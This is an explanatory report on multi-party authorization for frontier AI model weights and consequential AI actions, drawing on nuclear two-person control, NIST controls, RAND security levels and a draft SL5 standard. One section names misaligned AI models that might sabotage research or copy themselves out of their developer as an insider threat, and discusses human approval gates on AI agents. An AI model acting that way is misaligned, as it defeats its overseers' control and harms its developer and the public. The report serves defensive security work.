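# Multi-party authorization for frontier AI weights and high-stakes AI actions

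## What multi-party authorization is and why it is proposed for AI

Multi-party authorization is a rule that access or an action requires the consent of two or more authorized parties. Written procedure or the technology itself can enforce it. A familiar example is a bank vault that opens only with two keys, each held by a different employee. The practice is older than the nuclear launch procedure many people associate it with. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces it back at least to 1855, when a British railway company carried gold in safes with two different locks and kept the keys at opposite ends of the route. Security researchers, AI companies and policy analysts now propose the same rule for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. It would apply to accessing the files that make up such a model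 and to consequential actions that a person or an AI system can set off.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) explained that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. That includes the training computation, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this. He needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but he may be able to work that out from the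 weights.

The loss is also permanent, because a company can cancel a stolen password but not weights on someone else's machine. A developer that serves a model over the internet can monitor what customers do with it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. It cannot monitor a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the model to remove the refusals that its developer built in. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Newer models eventually overtake a stolen one, but it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

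Weights are easier to secure than most secrets. They run to terabytes, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy in transit, and most people who use a model in their work never need to read the weights directly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A company can isolate the weights as a single digital object and require a second person to approve access to them, which it cannot do for an idea a researcher remembers.

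### Whom the proposals guard against

The simplest adversary is an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. If that account alone can download the weights, the outsider can too, because the system cannot distinguish the outsider from the employee. Under multi-party authorization, a colleague must also approve the download and may question an unusual request, such as one for a full copy of the model on a Sunday night.

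An employee may also act knowingly, for money or under threat. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of the RAND report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups extortion, bribes and insider threats as one category of attack. Security specialists use "insider" to mean anyone who misuses legitimate access, as well as anyone who is controlled by an attacker or whose account is. Access controls work in much the same way against a corrupt employee as against a frightened one, although the moral difference between them is large.

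A company leader acting alone is a harder case, because a leader can usually change the rules. The worry is an old one in politics. Pedersen sets two-person control beside the early Roman Republic, which elected two chief executives in place of one, and beside James Madison's defence in 1788 of dividing the powers of the US government: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Carried over to an AI company, the argument is that nobody, however senior, should be able to take sole command of a highly capable model. A second key does little here if it belongs to an employee whom the leader can dismiss, which is one reason for seeking key holders outside the company. (A key holder is any person or institution whose consent counts towards an authorization, with or without a literal key.)

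The remaining adversary is the AI system itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, describes models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as "a distinct form of insider threat". This includes both models that an attacker has compromised and misaligned models, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. The draft leaves defences specific to misaligned models to later versions, but notes that measures against states cover much of the same ground. Multi-party authorization is relevant because an AI agent holds accounts and permissions much as an employee does, and requiring human consent limits what the agent can do with them on its own.

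### The definition in NIST's catalogue

The usual reference point is *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The SL5 draft also builds on it. The catalogue's control AC-3(2), "dual authorization", requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for whichever privileged commands or other actions it specifies. (A privileged command is one that ordinary users cannot give, such as changing who has access to a server.) According to the accompanying discussion, such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute" and are meant to reduce the risk from insiders.

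The protection from multi-party authorization depends heavily on which actions require it. Suppose a company requires two approvals to download the weights but lets a single administrator edit the list of approvers. The administrator can add an accomplice, or a second account of his own, as an approver and get the download approved that way. Changes to the approval rules, including the list of approvers, therefore need multi-party authorization too.

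NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty of approval to reduce the risk of collusion. Two people who always approve each other's requests have time to make a deal, or to stop reading what they approve. When approvers rotate, someone planning a theft cannot be sure who the partner will be. NIST also advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring a second approval when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. For example, an AI operator might see a model doing damage and need to shut it off while the second approver is asleep.

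The same catalogue offers a partial remedy for emergencies. Control AC-3(10), "audited override", allows people in certain roles to bypass an access control under conditions the organization defines in advance, and the system records each bypass. This brings back some of the original problem, because if one person can use the override, so can anyone who controls that person, and the audit record comes too late to retrieve stolen weights. A more promising arrangement requires two people to release the weights or start a dangerous action, but only one to halt the system. This suits AI well as long as stopping is the safe choice, which it will not be for a system that keeps a hospital or a power grid running.

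### Neighbouring terms

*Frontier Model Security* (2023), a post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, uses "two-party control" and "multi-party authorization" for the same design, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access. Other terms in this area differ in ways that affect what a company has to build. NIST's *Glossary* states that its entries are not official or preferred definitions, and the definitions do differ.

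"Two-person control" has two meanings. In AC-3(2), it is another name for dual authorization, in which two people approve a command. NIST's *two-person control* entry, taken from a US national-security glossary, is narrower and more laborious because it requires two authorized people to keep material under continuous surveillance and control. The first, wider meaning is more useful for AI, where two-person control is multi-party authorization with two people.

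The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines two-person integrity as requiring at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to the protected item, each capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. Approval alone does not provide this protection. Two people may properly authorize a technician to enter a server room and replace a disk, but if the technician then works alone, nobody sees which disk leaves the building. NIST's *dual authorization* entry combines approval and presence by requiring "the presence and actions" of both people, and it repeats the condition about detecting errors. Even an honest partner fails that condition if they cannot follow what the other person is doing.

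Threshold approval, written k-of-n, is the general form of the rule, in which any k of the n key holders can authorize an action. A vault that needs both keys to open, each held by a different person, is two-of-two. If a third person also holds a key and any two of the three can open the vault, the rule is two-of-three.

Split knowledge limits what each holder knows. If a company encrypts its weights and divides the decryption key among several people, simply cutting the key in half would be a poor method, because each holder would have only the other half left to guess. NIST's *split knowledge* entry includes a stricter definition, under which anyone with fewer than k shares, the number needed to rebuild the key, learns nothing about it except possibly its length. In a two-of-three scheme, the key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder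 receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, so that one point leaves every value of the key equally likely. No administrator can switch this protection off, because it comes from the mathematics. It lasts only until the holders combine their shares, because somebody then has a working key.

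Separation of duties is the concept least closely related to multi-party authorization. It divides a job among different people, each of whom may act alone within their own part. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the example that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit of that access. No second person has to approve an administrator's actions, but a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice to hide the traces.

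### Guarding an asset and approving an action

These terms serve two purposes, which proposals for AI do not always distinguish. One is to guard the weights. The rule must then cover every copy, including backups, at all times, because a single lapse is enough to lose control of the weights permanently. Legitimate requests for a full copy should be rare, so the holders can take their time and treat each one with suspicion.

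The other purpose is to approve an action, such as an AI agent's request to pay an invoice, delete a database or put new code into service. An action is "gated" if the system will not carry it out until it has a record of the required approvals. The approvers have to judge whether each payment or piece of code is a good idea, which takes understanding as well as honesty, and they may have to do it many times a day. Some actions can be reversed, and refusing or delaying an action can also do harm. Evidence that two keys protect a vault is therefore only weak evidence that two reviewers will catch a subtle flaw in a program.

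### An illustrative calculation

All these arrangements rest on the premise, stated in the Missouri Office of Administration's computing standard *Separation of Duties*, that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. How much less likely depends on independence, the degree to which one key holder's error, corruption or coercion leaves the others unaffected. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, not measurements of AI companies.

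If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised over some period, a two-of-two scheme fails only when both are compromised, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A two-of-three scheme fails when at least two holders are compromised. If each holder's chance is p, that probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03% here. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a single cause compromises everyone at once, the two-of-two scheme's probability of failure rises to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.51%.

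| Rule | Failure, independent holders | Failure, with a 0.5% common cause | Works when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1.5% | 95% |
| Two-of-two | 0.01% | 0.51% | 90.25% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.53% | 99.3% |
| Three-of-three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 85.7% |

If the holders fail independently, adding a second person makes a failure a hundred times less likely. With the common cause included, a second person makes it only about three times less likely, and a third mandatory holder adds almost nothing.

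Common causes of this kind do occur, as in two robberies where the gang coerced both of a vault's keyholders. Pedersen recounts the Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport in 1983, in which a gang learned from an insider which two guards held the keys and parts of the combination to the vault, doused both with flammable liquid and left with £26 million in gold and other valuables. In Belfast in 2004, two Northern Bank officials with vault keys let robbers in to take £26.5 million because the gang was holding their relatives hostage. At an AI company, the common cause could also be a flaw in the software every approver uses to sign in, or a chief executive to whom they all report.

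The size of the pool matters too. If any two of twenty employees can approve a request, the chance that at least two of them are compromised is about 1.7%, again assuming independence. That is worse than trusting one carefully chosen person, though far better than the roughly 18% risk of letting any of the twenty approve alone. Rotating approvers requires a large pool, so it can weaken the protection it is meant to strengthen. A rota that lets only two named people approve on a given day reduces this risk, although a patient attacker can wait until two compromised people are on duty together.

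The last column of the table shows the effect on availability. If each holder is reachable 95% of the time, again independently, two-of-two works 90.25% of the time, so roughly one request in ten stalls. Two-of-three works 99.3% of the time, which is better than a single holder. Its failure rate is three times that of two-of-two when the holders are independent, but hardly different when a common cause dominates. On these numbers, two-of-three is the better choice in most circumstances.

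Stalled requests also tempt people to bypass the rule. According to Pedersen, a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained in 1904 that attendants at safe deposit companies often handled both keys to a customer's box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee blamed the attendants' courtesy or the customers' laziness.

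## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The best-known two-key procedure is the one for launching a nuclear missile. The United States keeps its Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, and two-officer crews control them from separate underground launch control centres. The procedure must allow a launch whenever the president orders one and prevent any launch the president has not ordered. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese for the Air Force wing that operates some of these missiles, calls the first requirement "positive control" and the second "nuclear surety". A second key helps with surety but makes positive control harder, because either key holder might be absent or unwilling.

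### How a launch crew handles an order

When an alarm sounds and a missile crew hears a coded message over a speaker, the officers must first check that the message is genuine. They compare a code in it with the code in a sealed envelope, called an authenticator. The authenticators sit in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to authenticate an order before they start to enable or launch a missile, so the deputy cannot just rely on the commander's word.

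The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how two officers would have carried out a launch at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a historic site. They would take two launch keys from a safe and each put one into a different console. The commander would call out the codes and the deputy would repeat them, then they would turn their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The crew's whole part would have taken less than five minutes. Today, according to Wiese, the missile must first be enabled with a code, and the crew then turns a key and three other switches simultaneously.

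One crew's key turn sends only a "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two separate crews. At Delta One, the second vote could also have come from an airborne command centre. In threshold notation, the rule is two-of-two inside each centre and two-of-n across the centres that can reach the missile.

Other centres also watch for votes that nobody ordered. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each silo and block a launch from it, and the safety rules give them at least 30 minutes to notice and block a single launch command. If only one centre can still do this, the Air Force must either lock the affected missiles in a safe position or run that centre under stricter rules. Except at times of raised readiness, those rules leave its launch panel with only the code for blocking a launch, so a crew that no other centre can check cannot launch a missile. Several centres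 can, however, override one that tries to obstruct an authorized launch.

Coded locks guard against a conspiracy among the officers. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, a permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code. Conspirators who hold every key still cannot use the weapon if the code is kept elsewhere. The safety rules also apply split knowledge to the people who handle the codes, so no individual or courier team may have access to a combination of codes that reveals how to enable or launch a weapon.

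### Handling, maintenance and screening

The U.S. Air Force applies a "two-person concept" to routine work on nuclear weapons, such as maintaining missiles and moving warheads. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) describes the concept's purpose as minimizing and detecting opportunities for a lone individual to perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon. Areas where the concept applies are called "no-lone zones". A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in one of these zones has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing.

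As in two-person integrity, each person must be able to detect a wrong step, and Air Force rules also require them to stop it and report it. The rules don't allow two people with only interim certification to form a team, or a guard controlling the entrance to count as the partner of someone inside. Before a simulated launch test, two people who were not on the maintenance team inspect the silo to confirm, among other things, that the team has disconnected the first-stage ignition cable. Fresh inspectors are useful because the people who did the work are likely to see what they expect to see.

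The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security. Both members of a pair must pass a reliability programme, which includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their records and qualifications, and an interview. Evaluation continues on the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses their nuclear duties. Wiese notes that the programme screens for both people who might turn a key without an order and people who might not turn it when ordered.

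Screened partners can still break a rule together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two occasions in 2013 when launch crews deliberately left their centre's blast door open while one officer slept. The rules allow one officer to sleep at a time, but only if the door is secured. The Air Force punished the commander and the deputy in both cases. These violations were minor compared with an unauthorized launch, but they show that a second person adds little protection once both have agreed to relax a rule.

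### What the rule leaves to the president

Only the US president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and launch crews are not there to judge whether a launch is wise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a command network of perhaps 250 ground, space and airborne systems that supports the president's authority. According to a companion briefing from the Service, the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president confirms his identity with codes that he reportedly carries on a card, and the military then transmits and carries out his decision.

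Other nuclear states appear to follow the same broad pattern. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, in all known cases the national leader or leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a human chain of command is supposed to deliver properly authorized orders and prevent unauthorized launches.

US officers can object to an authentic order only on the ground that it is illegal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Underground launch crews have little part in that consultation. Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975. He could not have learned this from the crew's codes, which authenticate a message but carry no information about the judgement behind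 it.

The president alone decides so that the United States can respond quickly to an attack. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide on a response. Critics of sole authority accept that he could not seek anyone's consent during such an attack, but argue that he could consult Congress in less extreme circumstances. Bills introduced in 2025 would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. Defenders of the prompt launch options reply that these strengthen deterrence and that a president remains free to wait. No such check on the president exists at present, so the two-key launch procedure is a poor precedent for restraining the head of an organization.

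### The conditions behind the rule

Two-person control of launches works under unusually favourable conditions that an AI company copying the rule would not automatically have. First, authorized launches are extremely rare. The United States has never fired a Minuteman in war, so an unexpected launch vote stands out, and the officers do not have to find one bad request among hundreds of good ones.

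Air Force personnel must also perform nuclear safety procedures exactly as written, so a partner can recognize a wrong step by comparing it with the checklist and does not have to work out what the other person is trying to achieve.

The two-person rule mostly protects physical things. One person cannot reach two switches 12 feet apart at once, and nobody can steal a warhead by copying it. Two-person teams inspect the numbered seals on launch equipment at each crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed, because a broken seal can reveal tampering that nobody saw.

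The two officers are also specialists, who have practised the same steps many times before they face a real order. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) records that Minuteman trainees completed 25 to 30 simulator sessions before leaving initial training. Wiese describes further simulator and classroom training every month.

Finally, the default is to refuse. Crews leave the launch switches alone until an authenticated order arrives. In an emergency, commanders may depart from many of the safety rules, but nobody may use a weapon without a valid order. Refusing to launch is harmless on an ordinary day but could be very harmful under attack, so the Air Force trains crews to comply with a genuine order and lets other launch centres override a centre that obstructs one.

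### Whether more guards mean more security

Adding more people may not make nuclear weapons safer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that additional guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

One reason extra guards can fail to improve security is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several protections or an addition creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Each new guard is a potential insider threat, so a larger guard force, like a larger pool of approvers, is more likely to include someone corrupt. Another reason is social shirking, where guards may be less careful because they expect others to notice problems. The last is overcompensation, where people take greater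 risks because they feel better protected. A base that has doubled its guard force might become more willing to move weapons around.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism could make security worse, but not how often it does so at real facilities.

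A reasonable reply to Sagan is that much depends on how the extra people fit into the system. His insider problem is most serious when each new guard can open the door alone. If opening it takes two people, a corrupt new guard still has to find a partner. Shirking has to be severe to cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose a lone inspector catches 90% of errors. Two inspectors who miss errors independently will do better as long as each catches more than about 68%, because both will then miss the same error less than 10% of the time.

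Common-mode error is harder to guard against, and the best defence is to make the checks different from one another. Each US warhead, for example, has two "stronglinks", gates that block the electrical energy needed for a detonation until they receive a particular signal. A human has to enter the signal for one, while the other typically responds to the weapon's path in flight. The Department of Defense reasons that if a flaw causes one stronglink to fail, the other will still protect the weapon. Two people are rarely this independent, since they often share a checklist, a commander and habits.

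### The Minot–Barksdale transfer

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The main public account is the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense. The plan was to ferry two pylons, each holding six missiles without warheads. Staff at Minot then swapped one of the chosen pylons for another. They recorded the change in the movement plan but not in the documents crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside.

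Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew opening the storage facility had to verify the payload of every missile there, and the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew each had to verify the load again. None of the four did so properly. *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from the US military news service DVIDS, adds that a control centre failed to check the pylons' status in a database. The B-52's navigator inspected only the harmless pylon, under the right wing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload it. Senator Carl Levin said in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008) that nobody noticed the weapons were missing for more than 36 hours.

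The four checks were not independent, because everyone involved believed that the missiles were unarmed. The crews had also picked up the same shortcuts. The first verification should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews routinely hitched up the trailer while the verification was still under way. Placards and orange cones had once marked pylons of unarmed missiles, but by 2007 a sheet of paper was considered enough. Some personnel did not think that "verify" meant a physical check. Each group may also have shirked because it could assume that three others were checking, although the Defense Science Board did not test that explanation.

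The mistake also put the weapons outside the two-person concept, because people apply a no-lone zone to an object only if they know it is a nuclear weapon, and here they did not. Inspectors had also missed the decline in standards. The board traced the decline to more than a decade of falling attention to nuclear work after the Cold War.

The crew that towed the missiles away at Barksdale discovered the error because it followed the procedure and inspected them. It had the same instructions as the crews at Minot but had taken no part in the preparations there. This is some evidence that a separate check is valuable, although this check came only after the warheads had crossed the country.

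The remedies focused on custody and storage rather than a fifth inspection of the payload. The board recommended restoring a signed change of custody, with serial numbers, each time a weapon passed from one crew to the next. The Air Force had dropped this step for bomber weapons but kept it for missile warheads. In January 2008, the service rewrote its handling rules and barred bases from storing nuclear and other weapons together, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It also wanted the same person to account for munitions and act as custodian of the weapons, so that it would be harder to leave the job of knowing where they were to somebody else.

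## RAND's security levels and the draft Security Level 5 standard

The Air Force responded to the Minot transfer by tightening custody of its weapons. An AI company must similarly decide who may hold a copy of its weights, who may make one and who must agree first. RAND's 2024 report ranks attackers and lists the defences needed against each rank. The draft Security Level 5 (SL5) standard of March 2026 addresses the highest rank and applies two-person rules to both the weights and the rooms that hold them.

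### Five attackers and 38 ways in

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The weakest are amateur hackers, and the strongest are the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system reaches one of the first four levels if it can probably stop attackers of the corresponding class. SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attackers of the strongest class.

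The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to score how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. The scores are rounded opinions, not measured success rates, and the experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes than about the other three.

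Multi-party authorization helps directly against only some of the attacks on this list, namely stolen credentials, bribery and extortion, because each may give an attacker just one person's access. RAND points out that a spy recruiting an employee can hide who he works for and pretend to serve a cause the employee already believes in. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might copy a file believing this will slow it down. A second approver, who has not heard the spy's story, can ask why anyone needs the copy.

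However, an attacker who finds a forgotten and poorly guarded copy of the weights needs nobody's approval, and one who exploits a flaw in the access control software can skip the approval step. Two employees can also do little to stop an attacker if their executives have agreed to cooperate with the attacker, a case RAND lists as "organizationally approved access".

### The level at which a second person appears

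Multi-party authorization first appears at SL3. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The table shows the main consent and supervision rules that each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Consent or supervision it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No second approver |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | No second approver |
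| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvers for sensitive code; several, including an executive, for a full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A waiting period for changes to the code that controls access; no person or pair can reach the stored weights without a further check |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone |

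RAND's SL3 measure called "multiparty authorization" is fairly narrow. It requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, including the software that people and programs use to access the weights. A single malicious change to that software could release the weights without anyone requesting a download. There must also be no way to bypass the rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the underlying files.

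A separate SL3 rule requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each instance of making full copies of the weights and to set the number of copies in advance. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND also says that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, at most 50 should be able to work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 should be able to run their own programs on them with a limit on how much data comes out.

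An output limit reduces the need for approvals, because a person who can extract only a little data cannot quickly steal a model. RAND suggests, for example, giving up to 50 accounts a quota of one gigabyte a month each. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model. But a thief may be satisfied with a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises companies to assume the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one person would need 100 months, and someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two. Personal quotas, like personal approvals, therefore lose most of their value if a single flaw compromises every account.

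SL4 also addresses the risk that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from another overnight. RAND therefore recommends a delay of, for example, 24 hours before a change to the access software takes effect, so that other people can see it and block it. The delay takes little effort to add, but it protects against false consent only if somebody reads the proposals.

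RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail completely. Two approvers who sign in through the same software therefore do not count as two layers.

### A draft for the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the group behind the draft standard, similarly describes current best practice as insufficient for SL5. It adds that on the present path SL5 will probably not be achieved before AI systems can automate AI research.

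The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Its technical track includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It takes existing controls from the NIST catalogue, including dual authorization, and adds guidance for AI companies. The acknowledgements list security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement.

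The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use state infrastructure and access that its government has developed over decades. The main target Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company's best models would be worth more doing research internally than serving customers.

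An attacker on this scale has the resources to recruit, threaten or hack two people, so dual authorization can only be one of several barriers. A second approver still makes the operation harder and adds someone who might report a suspicious approach.

### Custodians and the rooms they guard

The draft's rules protect "covered models", which are frontier models that have passed a capability threshold and been designated by a company for SL5 protection. Under the draft, companies should require dual authorization mainly for operations on these models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them.

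Thiergart and colleagues sort all staff into five sensitivity levels by how close their work brings them to the covered models. Those at the top level are custodians. At least one custodian must take part in every dual authorization of an operation on the weights, so two less thoroughly vetted employees cannot release the weights on their own. The second person need not be a custodian. Staff at the fourth level must sign an acknowledgement of dual authorization, which suggests they will often fill this role.

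A company can enforce the rule through split knowledge or through an approval workflow, which is software that waits for both people to consent. A workflow is easier to change and can show approvers exactly what they are agreeing to, but whoever controls it may be able to forge an approval. Split knowledge prevents this. Using both would be safer for releasing a full copy, though the draft allows either.

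The draft requires two-person integrity in its secure areas, called Red Zones, which means two authorized people must be present at all times. Red Zones are windowless, shielded enclosures built to standards derived from US intelligence facilities. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following another person in. Custodians may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including fourth-level staff and equipment suppliers, must have a custodian with them continuously.

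This rule affects far more people than those who handle the weights. All equipment on the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone, including terminals in remote offices. A researcher who is not a custodian would need an escort to use a terminal. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to vet many of them to the top level or ration their time on the network. Vetting more researchers to that level would enlarge the pool of people who can approve operations on the weights. It would be better to separate permission to enter a Red Zone from authority to approve these operations, but the draft uses the same level for both.

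Staffing is another cost. If "at all times" means day and night, rather than only when someone is inside, keeping two people in each zone would take 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before leave and training. The draft also does not repeat the usual condition that each person must be able to detect a wrong step, so a custodian who knows little about hardware could count as a technician's partner.

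### How the weight enclave reduces the number of approvals

Requiring two people to approve each use of a model by a program would quickly become unmanageable. The draft avoids this with "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the SL5 network that contain the covered models and the systems that need direct access to them. Code can enter an enclave and results can leave it, but only through controlled connections.

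A researcher who wants to study, for example, how a covered model represents chemical knowledge must write the program outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive coding inside it. The company tests the program and adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has changed it since. The AI chips inside the enclave check the signature and run only signed programs, even if an attacker controls the computer they are attached to. The results leave through a connection whose hardware limits how much data can pass.

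People approve the program rather than each run, so the company can run it a thousand times on one approval. The chips in the design also support remote attestation, which gives a distant party cryptographic proof of a chip's hardware and the software it is running. A key holder could use it to check that the approved system is in place before releasing a share of a key.

The output limit restricts how much data can leave the enclave even if an approval was a mistake. It applies to the whole enclave rather than to each person, so a thief cannot get more data out by taking over more accounts. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the exact limit. RAND gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example for its own hardware cap at SL4. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to extract a full copy, or two years if the useful size is ten times smaller.

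Larger transfers must use encrypted disks or other physical media. These transfers are slow and conspicuous, so two people can reasonably examine each one. This approach only works if a model is much larger than the outputs it needs to send, and the draft requires other controls when it isn't.

Experiments run by AI systems take place outside the enclave. In the draft's main case, a covered model designs experiments and writes the code for them, perhaps faster than people could review it. That code can run without the full human review, on confined machines with limited privileges in the wider SL5 network, while the weights stay in the enclave. This is a sensible way to protect the weights without asking people to approve every experiment, but it does little to establish whether each experiment is a good idea. The wider network also contains valuable research that an experiment might leak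 or damage.

According to the draft, even signed code has a weakness, because an attacker may be able to combine individually harmless, authorized operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having a chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order, or combining small operations into larger units that engineers can verify as a whole, but they list the feasibility of both methods as an open question. Human approvers face the same difficulty when each examines one program and nobody considers what the programs do together.

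Commercial hardware does not yet provide everything the enclave needs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally do not aim to withstand physical attacks. Until that changes, the enclave's security depends heavily on the people with physical access to it.

### What the draft leaves to each company

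Each company decides which models count as covered and which commands need two people, and its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the secure facilities. A company could therefore require two approvals for copying the weights but let one engineer sign the code that runs in the enclave. The draft requires this code to be tested and signed, but does not specify that two people must agree to the signature. RAND's SL5 is more explicit because it includes the SL3 rule that two people must approve sensitive code.

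Thiergart and colleagues present version 0.1 as a partial standard and let companies set the missing details to suit their circumstances. Some flexibility is reasonable because companies have different systems and a fixed list of commands would soon become outdated. RAND notes that a framework that is too flexible may leave a company insecure even if it follows the instructions, while one that is too rigid may distract it from its particular needs. A short compulsory list of actions would avoid most of this problem. It could cover copying weights, releasing keys, signing enclave code, raising the output limit and changing the list of approvers.

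The draft also offers weak protection against a company's own leadership. It does not require any key holder to come from outside the company, so all the approvers may answer to the same chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether certification by the company provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The draft Security Level 5 standard requires each network connection between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. It has no similar rule for approvers, such as requiring them to come from different departments or use different sign-in systems.

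### Whether private vetting is good enough

Under the draft, every employee fills in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire. Employees at the top two levels and their referees also go through interviews, and custodians undergo a new check every 13 months. However, a company can only consult sources legally available to private employers, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff.

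Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such vetting may be too weak for the attacker they assume. They describe dual authorization as "particularly important given the limitations of private-sector vetting", because it reduces the damage that one compromised person can do. But poor vetting also makes it more likely that an attacker will control both approvers. In the earlier hypothetical pool of 20 approvers, raising each person's chance of being compromised from 1% to 5% makes it nearly 16 times more likely that at least two are compromised, increasing the probability from about 1.7% to about 26%.

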